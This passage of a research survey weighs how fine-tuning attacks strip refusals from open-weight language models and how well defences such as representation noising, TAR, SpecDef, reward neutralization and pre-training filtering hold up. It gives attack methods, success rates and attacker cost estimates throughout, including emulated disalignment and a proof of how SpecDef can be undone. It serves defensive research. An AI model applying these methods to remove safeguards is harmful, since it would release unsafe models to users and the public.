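However, a high initial refusal rate was not enough for training to remove the model's safety behavior. The model initially refused 94% and 91% of the requests in two other harmless datasets, but after training, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with the first and 69% with the second. In the first dataset, the refusals depended on a surface feature that the model could learn to ignore, so it could fit the answers without becoming more willing to comply in general. Wang and colleagues cannot yet tell in advance whether a dataset has such a feature.

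Harmful answers remained much more effective. In the main comparison, also on Llama 3.1 8B, the average harm score on the same 520 requests was 1.13 after training on ordinary data, 2.82 after harmless data that the model tended to refuse, and 4.64 after harmful data. The results here too depend on the measure. In one test, training on 1,000 harmless examples produced an attack success rate of 94% when the judge counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but an average harm score of only 2.47. Many of the replies were evidently neither refusals nor very harmful.

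The account explains why ordinary instruction data had little effect in these experiments, since a chat model refuses very few everyday requests, but it doesn't explain the collapse after 100 random Alpaca examples in the September experiments. That may be a different kind of failure, in which large changes to all the parameters damage refusal along with other abilities. The question is far from settled, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including similarity between the new data and the original safety data.

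Two other groups reported large safety losses from small harmless datasets in 2026. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu et al., 2026) reports that safety scores fell by about 50 percentage points on average across 16 models. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung et al., 2026) reports attack success rates of 54.8% to 81.7% on four OpenAI models after training on 10 harmless preference pairs.

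### When training a model to refuse makes it comply

Preference training can weaken refusals even when every label favours the safer answer. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely while other answers become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that those other answers can mean the opposite of the chosen one.

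An invented example with one-word answers shows how a model can lose its safety training without harmful answers in the data. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its internal state, and has another list for each word it could write next. It scores each word by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. In this example, each list has two entries, and the first entry in a word's list reflects how strongly the word expresses denial. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1).

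If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", which is (−1, 2). This direction points away from denial because "Never" expresses denial more strongly than "No". Each word's score changes in proportion to the dot product of its list with (−1, 2). The last column shows the probabilities after the state has moved by half of (−1, 2).

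| Word | Dot product with (−1, 2) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 60% | 33% |
| Never (rejected) | −6 | 30% | 1% |
| Yes | 4 | 10% | 66% |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now about 24 times as likely, so the loss has fallen as intended. But "Yes" is now the most likely answer. Real training also changes the words' own lists, which would make "No" somewhat more likely.

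Razin and colleagues saw this in models trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

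For longer answers, the problem depends on how similar the model's internal states are while it processes the two answers. Razin and colleagues add up the states over all the words of each answer, which gives H_w for the chosen answer and H_l for the rejected one, and define a similarity score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The name stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". A high score means that lowering the rejected answer's probability is likely to lower the chosen answer's probability too. In tests on general preference data, the chosen answer's probability fell more for pairs with higher scores. Comparing the wording of the answers did not predict these falls.

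They then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a public benchmark, and a judge model labelled the answers as refusals or not. They always ranked a refusal above a compliant answer and used a separate reward model to break ties. Since the models already refused most of the prompts, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

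DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. No harmful answer had been marked as preferable to a refusal, and refusal was the only goal of the training.

Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and training on those pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented refusal rates from falling, but raised them less than filtering did. Most of the pairs they kept contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Pairs of two compliant answers caused the same problem as pairs of two refusals.

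That last result matters for anyone who uses HH-RLHF as intended, because few of the answers the dataset marks as harmless are refusals. Many of its pairs probably contain two non-refusals, and DPO on them could weaken a model that already refuses well. The remedy also makes displacement a less convincing explanation for the collapse of Llama-2-Chat 13B in Yi and colleagues' reversed training, where a compliant answer was usually paired with a refusal.

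Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also fits a flawed version of the original problem, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the answers in the data. The ideal solution to that version cuts the probability of those answers to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Their alternative loss strengthens the penalty as an answer's probability falls. It reduced displacement in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, but they did not test it on refusals.

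### Inverting safety training without training

If a developer publishes both a pre-trained model and its safety-trained version, anyone who can run both can calculate how strongly safety training favoured or discouraged an answer, without any preference labels. The calculation uses the equation behind DPO, with the safety-trained model as π and the pre-trained one as π_ref.

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reward can be inverted while the models are running. The method combines the two models' probabilities for each next word so that words that safety training made less likely become more likely than they were in the pre-trained model. Its target is π_ref · exp(−r/β), the same as in OpenAI's accidental reversal in 2019.

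Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of models on harmful and harmless questions from three datasets. They instructed the pre-trained models to behave maliciously. As a control, they used the same kind of contrast but replaced the safety-trained model with the pre-trained model given a harmless instruction. The table shows the average share of harmful responses according to two automatic judges.

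| Model family | Pre-trained model alone | Control | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The method nearly doubled the harmful share on average, from 21% to 38%. Judging by the control, the safety-trained model accounted for 6 to 10 percentage points of that increase. The pre-trained model is the right comparison because an attacker needs it for the method and it has little or no safety training to remove. The attacker gains a model more likely to produce harmful answers than the pre-trained one, rather than a capable assistant that has stopped refusing.

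The same paper includes a rare experiment that reverses the preferences in HH-RLHF. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to imitate answers from the dataset, then used DPO to train some copies towards its preferences and others against them, at seven strengths. They compared the reversed copies with emulated disalignment applied to the safer copies. Emulated disalignment produced more harmful answers at most strengths, and safer models became more harmful once inverted. At the highest strengths, it did much worse than reversed training because its answers became very short.

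A reward model trained on the same preferences scored the answers, so this shows that reversed training moved models in the expected direction. The comparison doesn't show whether swapping the labels in HH-RLHF would remove refusals from a finished chat model, because the starting model had no separate safety training to undo.

Emulated disalignment requires the complete next-word probabilities of both models, which companies that keep their weights private rarely provide. The models must also share a vocabulary. The method generally worked better when the models came from the same family, but this isn't required.

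An attacker can also weaken refusal without harmful answers or fine-tuning, by editing a model's activations or weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely disabled its refusals, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and other components of refusal that remain after such a removal, so refusal involves more than a single direction.

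## Comparisons of released data with data an attacker makes

Training on harmful answers is still the most reliable way to remove a chat model's refusals without damaging its other abilities, so it matters where an attacker can get them. A few studies have trained the same model on data from different sources. None was designed to measure the value of released safety data, and their datasets differ in more than source, but the results suggest that most attackers would gain little from using a released dataset instead of making their own.

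### Six training sets on the same models

Alongside their reversed DPO experiments, Yi and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat and Baichuan2-Chat to imitate six sets of examples. Two sets, LIMA and WizardLM, were harmless. LIMA is a small, carefully chosen collection of helpful answers, and WizardLM is a much larger collection with answers from ChatGPT. Two others, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, paired published harmful questions with only the first line of an agreeing answer. AdvBench already included these lines, and GPT-4 wrote them for HarmfulQA. For the fifth set, each chat model wrote its own harmful questions and agreeing first lines after seeing a few examples. The sixth contained the full harmful answers from the 2023 red-teaming competition.

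The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench. An asterisk marks results where the training and test questions overlap.

| Training data | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Baichuan2 7B | Baichuan2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77% | 1.92% | 3.65% | 4.04% |
| LIMA (harmless) | 1.54% | 1.35% | 32.31% | 25.38% |
| WizardLM (harmless) | 1.92% | 1.54% | 15.77% | 9.04% |
| HarmfulQA questions, first lines only | 34.81% | 13.46% | 44.81% | 47.12% |
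| AdvBench questions, first lines only | 80.96%* | 56.15%* | 56.35%* | 83.27%* |
| Model's own questions and first lines | 81.35% | 54.42% | 58.85% | 79.81% |
| Competition questions, full answers | 97.88% | 74.42% | 71.73% | 75.77% |

The models' self-written material worked about as well as the AdvBench set, even though the AdvBench set had the advantage of containing test questions. It also came close to the full harmful answers in the competition data. Averaged over the four models, the success rate on AdvBench was 69% with self-written material and 80% with the competition data. On two other sets of harmful questions, self-written material averaged 86% and 83%, compared with 88% and 77% for the competition data. An attacker with only the chat model could therefore have got most of the effect.

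Harmless data weakened Baichuan2's safety training far more than Llama's. After training on LIMA, the smaller Baichuan2 model answered nearly a third of the AdvBench requests, while Llama kept refusing. An attacker doesn't need harmful data, whether released or home-made, to do substantial damage to a model as fragile as Baichuan2.

The sets also differ in size. The published ones range from 468 training examples for AdvBench to 31,138 for WizardLM, and Yi and colleagues tuned the training separately for each set. Size does not explain the main pattern, because HarmfulQA supplied 1,764 examples, nearly four times as many as AdvBench, but worked much less well. Overlap between the training and test questions does not explain it either. When the test questions came from HarmfulQA, the smaller Llama model answered 41% of them after training on HarmfulQA and 89% after training on AdvBench.

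One possible reason is that Llama already answered 30% of the HarmfulQA questions before any training, compared with under 1% of AdvBench. If the damage comes from teaching a model to answer what it would have refused, as Wang and colleagues proposed for harmless data, training on HarmfulQA would do less damage because it contains fewer such questions. The chat model had produced the self-written questions as examples of harmful requests, so it would probably have refused more of them.

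The self-written questions did not need to resemble the test questions. By Yi and colleagues' measure of similarity, only 122 of about 2,900 test questions were close to any self-written one. This weakens the argument that a released collection helps attackers by covering many kinds of harm.

Full answers also preserved more helpfulness, at least in the smaller Llama model. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests helpfulness in conversation, fell from 6.70 to 6.33 with the competition data, 6.17 with its own material, 5.36 with AdvBench and 4.24 with HarmfulQA. Models that had learned only first lines sometimes agreed to help and then wrote nothing useful. The smaller Baichuan2 model, however, scored higher with its own material than with the full answers.

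### Published questions against generated ones

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained three chat models on two sets of 100 harmful question-answer pairs, and on ten pairs from each. One set, the shadow alignment data, came entirely from language models. The other paired questions people had written for a published red-team dataset with answers from Alpaca.

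The table shows the attack success rate on 50 harmful questions, measured with a classifier built for the purpose. Each figure is an average over three runs in which Gong and colleagues trained only a small adapter.

| Model | Before | 10 generated | 10 published | 100 generated | 100 published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 2.0% | 8.0% | 90.7% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| Beaver 7B | 40.0% | 48.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
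| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.0% |

The set with published questions was stronger in nearly every comparison, and by a very large margin with ten examples on Llama. That margin depended on the training method. When Gong and colleagues updated all of Llama's parameters, the rates with ten examples were 34.0% and 43.3%. With 100 examples and an adapter, the gap on Llama was about 13 points, or six or seven of the 50 test questions.

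Gong and colleagues say the difference arose because more of the published questions were harmful. The shadow alignment categories included legal, financial and health advice, and the samples Yang and colleagues print from those categories include how to treat chronic pain and how to evict a tenant legally. A chat model may well answer such questions already, so training on them would do little to weaken its refusals.

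Gong and colleagues tested this by building new sets of ten from questions that all three models had refused. On Llama, the success rate with generated data rose from 8.0% to 49.3%, though it varied widely between runs. The rate with the new set of published questions reached 88.7%. Choosing refused questions therefore closed about half of the gap on Llama but very little of it on Beaver, so something else about the data must also matter. The answers had different authors, for instance, and the generated pairs were more than twice as long.

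This is the best available evidence that released data can work better than home-made data, though it covers only one home-made set. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for questions that it would refuse, but they did not select the ones that the target models refused. An attacker could do so without any published dataset by testing the questions on the target model. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, questions that the models wrote themselves worked well.

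### Shadow alignment data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment

Zhang and colleagues also used the shadow alignment data to check their comparison of six training methods. They replaced their own 390 examples with the 100 published pairs and added refusals for DPO and ORPO. The average unsafety score across all methods and models was 0.44 with the published pairs, 0.52 with their own data and 0.29 before training.

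The ranking of the methods stayed much the same. ORPO had the highest average, at 0.61 with the shadow alignment data and 0.75 with the paper's own data. LoRA imitation averaged 0.48 and 0.59 respectively. Gemma 2 was again the most resistant model. With the shadow alignment data, only ORPO had much effect on it, raising its score to 0.54, compared with 0.80 with the paper's own data.

The kinds of harm changed more. Models that had lost their safety training again had similar profiles across categories when trained on the same dataset, but the profiles differed between datasets. Zhang and colleagues' own data made models more unsafe on financial advice, while the shadow alignment data had little effect on it, although both datasets include financial advice examples. A category label is evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn. Zhang and colleagues had used prompts to get around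 ChatGPT's refusals and picked unsafe answers by hand, whereas the shadow alignment answers to ordinary financial questions may have been ordinary advice.

Zhang and colleagues' data had other advantages. Their set was nearly four times as large, which probably mattered for ORPO, because it kept improving with more examples, but less for LoRA, which had levelled off at about 65. Their set also covered every category in the test, while the shadow alignment pairs leave out three categories that made up 934 of the 1,900 test questions. A gap of 0.08 is small given these disadvantages.

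Both datasets had mixed origins, partly released and partly home-made. As in Gong and colleagues' study, published questions with generated answers did somewhat better than data written entirely by models. Neither study tested published human preference labels.

### Whether knowing the safety data helps an attacker

Releasing a dataset could help attackers less directly, by revealing what a developer trained on. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that attackers could imitate the original safety data, and that developers should therefore keep that data confidential. They reason that safety training breaks more easily when later training data resembles the safety data.

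Hsiung and colleagues started from pre-trained Llama 2 models and gave them safety training on questions from BeaverTails, with refusals and other safe answers from Llama-2-Chat. They trained some copies on the safety examples most similar to the later attack data, and others on the least similar. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. The table shows the share of harmful answers after this fine-tuning.

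| Model and number of safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 5,000 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, 5,000 | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, 1,000 | 89.3% | 84.0% | 77.7% |

Similarity made no consistent difference for the smaller model. For the larger 13B model, it made a difference of up to 12 points, but the copies were not equally safe before the attack. Averaged over several versions of the experiment, the copies with the most similar data already gave harmful answers 5 to 6 points more often. This could account for about half of the 12-point gap and all of the other one.

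The experiment also varied the safety data and held the attack fixed, whereas an attacker would do the reverse. A direct test would give the safety dataset to one attacker but not another and compare the attacks they build. Even when the attack was least effective, the models gave harmful answers at least about 70% of the time, so keeping the safety data confidential would have offered little protection against an attacker with 100 harmful examples. Hsiung and colleagues found more consistent effects with harmless fine-tuning data, where the advice may be more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers.

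### What a home-made dataset costs

The shadow alignment work is a good basis for estimating how much work released data saves an attacker. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 50 questions at a time in each of 13 categories and collected 16,250. Removing duplicates left 11,692 (72%). With two answers to each question, this made 23,384 question-answer pairs.

The answers averaged about 170 words and totaled roughly 4 million words, or a little over 5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $60 per million tokens, which is high for a language model, generating the entire collection would cost a little over $300, and a set of 100 pairs would cost less than $2.

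Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $1.50 per red-team conversation, not counting the much larger cost of engineering and computing. The generated pairs cost between one and two cents each. Anthropic's conversations have several turns and record what real people tried, so the two are not equivalent. But an attacker who uses the released data saves only the cost of making data that works equally well for the attack, and Anthropic's costs are little help in estimating that.

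Labour probably matters more than the price of the text. Checking 100 pairs by hand, as Yang and colleagues did, would take five hours at three minutes a pair. Using a released dataset can still involve some of this work, as Qi and colleagues also checked the examples they took from Anthropic's release. BeaverTails saves more labour because annotators have already marked each answer as safe or unsafe. *Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, filtered BeaverTails down to 18,106 examples, each with an unsafe question, an unsafe answer and a matching safe answer.

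A released dataset therefore probably saves an attacker a few dollars and up to a day's work. Its questions may also be more effective than the attacker's own, particularly if the attacker uses only ten. These savings could matter to a person with little skill or patience, but would matter little to an organised group.

The released chat model is worth much more to an attacker than the data. Yi and colleagues trained both the pre-trained Llama 2 7B and its chat version on the same competition answers. The pre-trained model then answered 80.77% of the AdvBench requests but scored 3.11 on MT-Bench, about half of the chat version's 6.33. Turning the pre-trained model into an equally good assistant would take far more work than writing 100 harmful examples.

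### Questions, answers and labels

Questions are the easiest part of a dataset to replace. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate thousands, and Yi and colleagues had the chat models in their experiments generate their own. Gong and colleagues found that some questions work better than others, so a good published list has some value, but an attacker can also find effective questions by testing them on the target model.

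Harmful answers are harder to get because the best chat models refuse to write them. Researchers have still obtained them from sources including an older commercial model, ChatGPT with prompts that got past its refusals, and Alpaca. Alpaca's short answers worked well in Gong and colleagues' tests, so the answers do not have to be good to remove refusals. BeaverTails already contains harmful answers, and *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used only its questions because training on the dataset produced an unsafe model.

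Human preference labels would be the hardest part to reproduce. Ji and colleagues annotated BeaverTails in two stages and worked to align the annotators' judgements with the researchers'. An attacker would struggle to repeat this at the same scale, but the attacks in these studies did not need human labels. An attacker who writes a compliant answer and has the target model write a refusal already knows which to mark as chosen, and the successful ORPO attack on Gemma 2 used pairs made this way.

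Human labels would matter more to an attacker who wanted fine distinctions, such as which of two harmful answers is worse, perhaps to train a reward model that favours more serious harm. However, Puri and Prakash reversed two reward models with 1,000 synthetic pairs. Human labels are therefore the part of the data that an attacker needs least, although they are the most expensive to replace. Of the parts an attacker does need, the answers are the hardest to get.

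### How independent home-made data are

Released data are redundant only if attackers could make their own without any published data. That is less certain than the experiments suggest, because public safety research contributed to nearly all of the data made in them. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from work by Shen and others, and Yang and colleagues adapted the instructions they gave GPT-4 from the same work. Yi and colleagues gave their models a few sample questions before asking for more.

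The models that write the data also depend on public releases. According to Gong and colleagues, Meta's preference training for Llama-2-Chat combined its own data with open datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The harmful questions that Llama-2-Chat wrote for Yi and colleagues may therefore partly reflect HH-RLHF. The experiment shows that an attacker does not need to download HH-RLHF, but not what would have happened if the dataset had never existed.

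This dependence is probably weak. Meta also used its own safety data, and the ordinary text used in pre-training covers crime and violence. Harmful questions are easy to think of, and a company's usage policy lists subjects for them. Withholding one more dataset of the usual kind would change very little now. If the whole field had never published such data, though, early attackers might have faced somewhat more work, and researchers would have lost the same material.

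Researchers already treat the public datasets as interchangeable. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists BeaverTails and HH-RLHF among several possible sources of harmful pairs for simulating attacks. *Representation Noising* uses 100 examples from BeaverTails to repeat an attack whose data another group had withheld, and notes that the change of data might explain a difference in the results. Withholding the original examples prevented exact replication but not the attack.

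Released data is least redundant when it contains expert knowledge. Yang and colleagues point out that making biological or chemical weapons requires deep knowledge of specific fields. An attacker without that knowledge cannot write correct answers, and may not notice when a language model writes wrong ones. A dataset of accurate answers by specialists could teach a model new information as well as remove its refusals, and would be very hard to replace.

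The released collections contain few expert-written answers about dangerous subjects, so the estimate of a few dollars and a day's work applies to general safety data like that already published. The estimate is not a reason to think that releasing such expert-written answers would be safe.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would vary the source of each part of the data separately. For imitation, it would use four training sets, one for each combination of two question sources and two answer sources.

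| Training set | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully released | Published safety dataset | Same dataset |
| New answers | Published safety dataset | Made for the experiment |
| New questions | Made for the experiment | Written by the model behind the published answers |
| Fully home-made | Made for the experiment | Made for the experiment |

A published dataset has no answers to new questions, so the third set would need the model that wrote the original answers. This is possible with BeaverTails because Alpaca is available. All four sets should have the same number of examples, similar lengths and the same mix of subjects. They should also have the same share of questions that the target model refuses beforehand, since differences in this share appear to explain part of Gong and colleagues' result. A second version without that matching would show what an attacker gets from each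 source in practice.

Preference training needs a separate comparison, using three copies of the model. The first would train on published pairs with the human labels swapped. The second would train on the same questions, each with a compliant answer and a refusal made for the experiment. The third would train on the published pairs with random labels. If swapped labels removed no more of the safety training than random labels did, the human judgements would have contributed nothing to the attack.

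The people producing the home-made data should work without access to published harmful questions or answers, and should record their time and spending. Ideally, they would also use a language model not trained on public safety datasets. Few such models may exist, so a dataset written entirely by people would be a useful substitute.

Researchers should run each condition at several dataset sizes, from about 5 to 1,000 examples, with several random selections at each size. The target models should include recent large ones that reason before answering, and at least one that resists imitation as Gemma 2 does. The test should use several hundred questions from a separate source. At a success rate near 80%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points with 50 questions and less than 2 with 500. Judges should not know which data a model was trained on, and specialists should check accuracy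 on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Researchers could publish the scores and costs but keep the trained models and new harmful data private.

The most useful result would be the number of examples and hours of work an attacker needs with each data source to reach the same success rate and keep the same general ability. If attacker-made data matched released data at 25 or 100 examples, releasing another general safety dataset would save an attacker very little work. If released data still performed better at 1,000 examples, or performed better only when resistant models were trained on swapped human labels, the published judgements would give attackers something they cannot easily make.

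## Tests of defences and of retraining for safety

Developers can also use the released collections to protect models. BeaverTails contains thousands of the harmful answers that defences must prevent, and PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF supply preference pairs for retraining a model that has lost its refusals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain or repair it, and can use robust DPO if it suspects that someone has flipped labels in its data. But people who have downloaded the weights can skip these steps, so the only defences that still affect them are changes the developer made to the weights before release.

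### Representation noising

Representation noising, from 2024, is a change of this kind. Its designers argued that safety training suppresses a model's harmful abilities but leaves them intact, so fine-tuning can easily bring them back. *Representation Noising* describes training that tries to erase the information a model uses to produce harmful text. The loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

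L_harmless is the imitation loss on harmless text, and lowering it keeps the model useful. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it scrambles those activations. L_harmful is the imitation loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and makes those answers less likely.

The method needs both a harmful and a safe answer to each question. The researchers drew both the defence data and the attack data from their 18,106 BeaverTails pairs, for which Llama-2-Chat had generated the safe answers.

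In the main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 7B on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and used a classifier to score its answers from 0 to 1. The unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the protected model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra safety training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76 after the attack.

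The attack in this test used the same examples as the defence, which is the best case for a defender. The researchers had also trained the judge, a classifier, on BeaverTails, so the defence, the attack, the test questions and the judge all relied on one dataset. An OpenAI model gave similar results on a five-point scale, with 4.3 for the unprotected model after an attack and 1.8 for the protected one, so the judge does not seem to be the main problem.

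It mattered little whether the defence and the attack shared exact examples, but much more whether their examples came from the same source. When the researchers withheld five categories of harm from the defence and attacked with those, the protected model never scored above 0.14, against 0.40 to 0.81 for the unprotected model. The protected model scored 0.74 when they attacked with 100 examples built from the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had written for their tests, but only 0.06 when they used 100 BeaverTails examples. After the researchers extended the defence to 230 other instructions from Qi and colleagues' set, the attack that had scored 0.74 reached only 0.01.

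So the defence works best against attackers who use the released dataset, and the earlier experiments suggest that attackers have little need for that dataset. An attacker who writes new questions is in much the same position as the researchers were when they used Qi and colleagues' instructions. A developer can add more sources to the defence, but can't collect every set of questions an attacker might write.

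More aggressive training on BeaverTails itself also defeated the protection, and the protection's strength varied with the random seed used to build it. The protected model fully answered 71% of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%. The researchers left reverse preference training for future work.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa and others proposed tamper-resistant training (TAR) in 2024. The developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current model, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. After many repetitions, harmful fine-tuning should make slow progress. But the developer can simulate only a limited range of attacks, and an attacker can try others.

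Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested how long this protection lasts. Rosati also led the work on representation noising. The researchers tried to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B to pass WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge related to weapons. They ran each attack at five training speeds and counted the steps a model needed to score above 60%.

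| Defence | Score before the attack | Steps needed, slowest training | Steps needed, four faster speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10–30 |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | Not reached in 510 | 30–40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66–126 |

Attackers choose their own settings, so TAR should be judged by the fastest successful attack, which took 66 steps. At the slowest speed, 510 steps raised the score by less than two points. Attacks on TAR took roughly three to seven times as long as attacks on the undefended model, partly because the undefended model started closer to 60%. Rosati and colleagues report that TAR and representation noising also failed against harmful fine-tuning.

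### The argument that slowing training cannot be enough

Rosati and colleagues treat these defences as attempts to increase the number of steps that harmful training takes. To see what a defender can control, they use a standard result for the best method that relies only on gradients. In a simple bowl-shaped landscape, that method is sure to come within ε of the lowest possible loss after about

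√(2L · d² / ε) steps

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the weights the attacker wants, and L is a constant at least as large as the sharpest curvature of the loss. Increasing d is unpromising for a defender because a pre-trained model is usually already close to weights that suit a new task. Trapping the training in a bad spot is also unpromising, since such spots are rare and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase L. Making it 10,000 times larger would multiply the number of steps by 100.

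Their own defence, SpecDef, raises L without changing what the model writes. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input) and adds a layer beside each matrix to cancel the change. For example, a model that multiplies a number by 3 could instead multiply it by 30,000 and then by 0.0001. The result is the same, but if a training step changes 0.0001 to 0.0002, the output doubles. Training with ordinary steps therefore wrecks the model, and steps small enough to avoid this may be too small to have any effect.

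Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with harmful examples from BeaverTails. Without the defence, the harm score passed 60% after 40 to 293 steps. With a multiplier of one million, the model stopped producing coherent text within about 10 steps in every run, and harm scores stayed below 5%. A multiplier too small to stop an attack can speed it up, because the gradients are still larger. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the slowest training, runs ended after an average of 33 steps with a mean harm score of 67%, although in at least one of the three runs the model had stopped producing coherent text by then.

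The paper then proves that an attacker can undo this kind of defence. Under common assumptions about neural networks, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. If the largest singular value in a model with n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers. For instance, with k = 3, a factor of one million becomes three factors of 100. The defender can easily multiply M by a thousand, but the attacker only has to add a fixed number of layers in response.

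To measure the resources needed to undo SpecDef, the researchers applied it to every layer of a 360-million-parameter model. Undoing it required a model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would deter almost nobody from attacking a small model. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase in size would exclude many attackers, though not a state or a large company.

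An attacker who notices the layers SpecDef adds could merge them back into their neighbours, as the researchers acknowledge. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people download open-weight models. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing safety training, but not for stopping someone determined to remove it.

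The proof covers defences that work by slowing training. It does not show whether a developer could remove something the attacker would then have to replace.

### Harmful reinforcement learning

All the attacks so far in this section train the model to imitate harmful answers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) considers an attacker who has no such answers to train on. The attacker gives the model a few harmful requests, has it write several answers to each, and uses a second model to score the answers from 0 to 10 for harmful detail. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In Cao's experiments, one to five requests were enough to raise harm scores from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 steps.

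Cao presents this attack as more dangerous than supervised fine-tuning, which he says needs thousands of examples. The results with 5 to 100 examples weaken that comparison. But the attack does show that withholding harmful answers would not be enough, because the model can write its own.

The proposed defence, Reward Neutralization, relies on the fact that this kind of reinforcement learning compares answers with one another. If every answer is a short refusal with a score of 0, the attack has no better answer to reinforce. But a long refusal that explains the danger may contain a detail that earns a slightly higher score and gives the attack a starting point. Cao therefore trains models to refuse briefly and without explanation, using 60 to 80 requests for each kind of harm.

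Whether an attacker can find an answer to reward depends on how often the model gives a usable one. If it does so 1% of the time, a group of ten answers contains at least one usable answer in about 10% of cases, so an attacker who samples 200 groups will almost certainly find one. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance over the same 200 groups is about 18%. The defence can make a successful attack much less likely, but an attacker can raise the chance again by sampling more.

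Cao tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on requests about biochemical hazards and cybercrime that the defensive training had not included. Protected models scored no more than 2 after 200 steps of the attack, while unprotected ones reached 7 to 9 within 50. The tests cover only two kinds of harm, each with its own defensive training, and an attacker limited to reinforcement learning. Someone with the weights could first fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples, which would probably produce the varied answers that reinforcement learning depends on.

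### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

The defences above start from a model that has already learned dangerous information. A developer can instead filter the pre-training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and others tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They reported that the models substantially resisted attacks that trained them on such material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

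Rosati and colleagues tested one of the filtered models and got a less favourable result. At the fastest training speed, it passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after 126 steps, compared with about 66 for TAR and 10 for the undefended Llama model. At the next speed down, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, whereas TAR had failed after 66. Filtering therefore lasted longer than TAR at both speeds, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. The two studies probably used different amounts of text per step and different standards for success, so their step counts are not directly comparable. The filtered model was also a different model from the rest, so the comparison with Llama and TAR is even rougher.

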